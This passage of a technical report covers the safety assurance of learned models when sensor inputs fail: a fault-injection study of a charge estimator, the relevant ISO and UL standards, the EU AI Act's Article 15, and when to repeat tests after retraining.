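The number of harmless faults would be just as misleading. More than half of the 372 faults change a reading by less than one millionth, because they affect only its last digits. Holding bits 3 to 10 at 1 changed nothing, since those bits were already 1. It would be true to report that the estimator "tolerated most faults", but readers would learn almost nothing about the effect of a broken voltage sensor.

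An assessor could reasonably conclude that the estimator needs protection from faulty inputs, especially faulty voltage readings, which moved the estimate most. A range check would catch some of these faults. Every fault in the table that raises a reading between 0.25 and 1 pushes it above 1, outside the scaled range. Faulty readings close to zero are harder to reject because zero is a permitted value.

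The assessor could not conclude that the complete system is safe. Skoglund and colleagues propose a simpler monitor to block dangerous estimates, but they did not test it. The monitor uses voltage and temperature, which are also inputs to the estimator. If one voltage sensor supplies both, its failure could cause a dangerous estimate and also prevent the monitor from blocking it. The assessor should ask for a second voltage measurement or a comparison with the amount of charge that has flowed in and out.

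The evidence has other gaps. The researchers compared faulty estimates with the model's clean estimates rather than with the true charge, so they measured how far each fault moved the estimate but not whether it became more or less accurate. They believe the results also illustrate what would happen during charging, but their recordings cover only discharge. They plan to test further failure modes and the monitor itself. For now, the experiment provides good evidence against using the estimator without protection, but only weak evidence that the proposed protection works.

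### What standards and laws require

Companies must follow the laws that cover them, but standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard. Guidance and recommended methods leave more choice.

ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers dangers caused by performance limits, such as a working camera that can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to learned models. Skoglund and colleagues write that the typical sensor failure modes in ISO 26262 include out-of-range, offset, stuck and oscillating signals. They select fault injection as a way to test whether comparisons between sensors can detect such failures.

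These documents can leave lost inputs uncovered. Hawkins' example deals with weaknesses in the learned model and assumes that another team handles hardware failures. The hardware team might test whether the car reports a dead camera, while the model team tests only working cameras in rain and fog. Neither team would then find out what the model does between the camera's failure and the report. The company should make one team responsible for that test.

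ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. Each project therefore has to make its own assurance argument. Hawkins lists several steps that are still binding on companies that follow the specification. These include setting pass or fail criteria for every test of an AI component and reporting any conditions in which the system only partly meets its safety requirements. The specification's introduction and contents list don't mention missing inputs. ISO lists the specification as due for revision.

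UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is similarly general. Schmitt and colleagues report that it requires learned functions to be "acceptably robust to data variation", and they criticise the existing standards for setting such goals without prescribing specific techniques. A company therefore has to decide whether missing data count as variation and how much robustness is acceptable.

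The main provision on this subject in the EU's AI Act is *Article 15* (European Commission). High-risk AI systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and providers must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, is an optional way to achieve robustness. The article doesn't mention missing inputs or set a limit on degradation.

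The obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, and the National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

The AI Act applies to aircraft through the existing aviation rules. The amendment in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the high-risk requirements to be taken into account in future aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, will therefore work with these requirements through aviation law. The Act similarly applies to road vehicles through vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 of the Act does not directly bind the maker of the braking vehicle.

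The Spanish AI authority AESIA (2025) has published a non-binding guide to the robustness part of Article 15. It cites a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, which lists safely interrupting operation as one possible response to anomalies. The guide's two running examples are a system for detecting false reports and a system for staff promotions, so it offers little help with a failed camera. A European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in preparation when the guide appeared.

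The table compares these texts with the United Nations and FDA rules on sensor failures described earlier.

| Text | Status | Treatment of lost inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary standard | Covers sensor failures and highly recommends fault injection |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Covers poor performance of working sensors |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification with requirements for users | General safety argument; no mention of missing inputs in the introduction or contents list |
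| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | General requirement for robustness to data variation |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with postponed application | Covers "faults" but does not mention missing inputs |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding in countries that apply it | Generally requires a request to take over after a serious failure |
| UN rules of June 2026 | For adoption through national or regional law | Require a safety case, without a single performance measure |
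| FDA order on glucose monitors | Binding on makers of these devices | Names signal dropout but sets no maximum gap |

Only the FDA order explicitly lists signal dropout as a risk, and it covers one type of medical device, so complying with the more general texts doesn't show that a company has tested how its model handles a particular loss. An assessor still needs the fault list, the results and the reasons for each limit.

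### When to repeat the tests

A safety case describes a particular version of a system, and Bloomfield and colleagues treat it as a living document. They expect a company that retrains a model to repeat earlier tests and check that performance has not worsened. If the safety case covers lost inputs, the repeated tests have to include them. Tests with every sensor working would have shown little difference between Yan and colleagues' two versions of one detector, but only one version could still find objects with cameras alone.

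Retraining can also make the monitor less reliable. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a model that learns to estimate its own confidence, and a monitor that raises an alarm when the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold needs to be recalibrated after every change to the model, because the same value may then correspond to a different level of risk.

| Change | What may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
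|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Tolerance of losses and fit with the monitor | All important loss patterns, with the monitor running |
| New camera or driver software | Fault list, substitute values and detection times | Real disconnections, then injected faults based on the recordings |
| New monitor threshold | Missed losses and false alarms | Detection tests and long fault-free drives |
| New city, speed or season | Coverage and tolerable degradation | Loss patterns in the new conditions |
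| Unlisted failure in service | Completeness of the fault list | A new test that imitates the failure |

Repeating everything takes time, and delaying an update that corrects a serious fault can be dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing the risk of an update against the risk of keeping the old version. They also suggest releasing a new version in stages, which limits the damage from an unexpected problem. Several versions may then be on the road at once, so the company has to keep separate test results and failure records for each.

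ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining and re-approving a model. For the braking vehicle, field data can show whether the camera fails only once in 10,000 hours. In 100,000 hours of driving, the company would expect about 10 failures. If it recorded 25, the excess would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Camera failures would then use up about two and a half times their planned share of the risk budget, even if the model and monitor worked exactly as they did in the tests.

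At first, field data can only loosely limit estimates of how often rare accidents happen. In one of Bloomfield and colleagues' illustrations, a fleet records 110 disengagements, in which the automated system gives up control, in 1.4 million miles. This supports a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles with 95% confidence, compared with about 2 for conventional US vehicles. A company can learn much sooner from losses of sensors, signals and features, because each loss provides a detection time, a record of the substitute values and a system response to compare with the tests.

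Logs that start only when the monitor raises an alarm leave out the losses it missed, so the company also needs to store samples of ordinary driving and search them for frozen images, long gaps and conflicting sensor readings.
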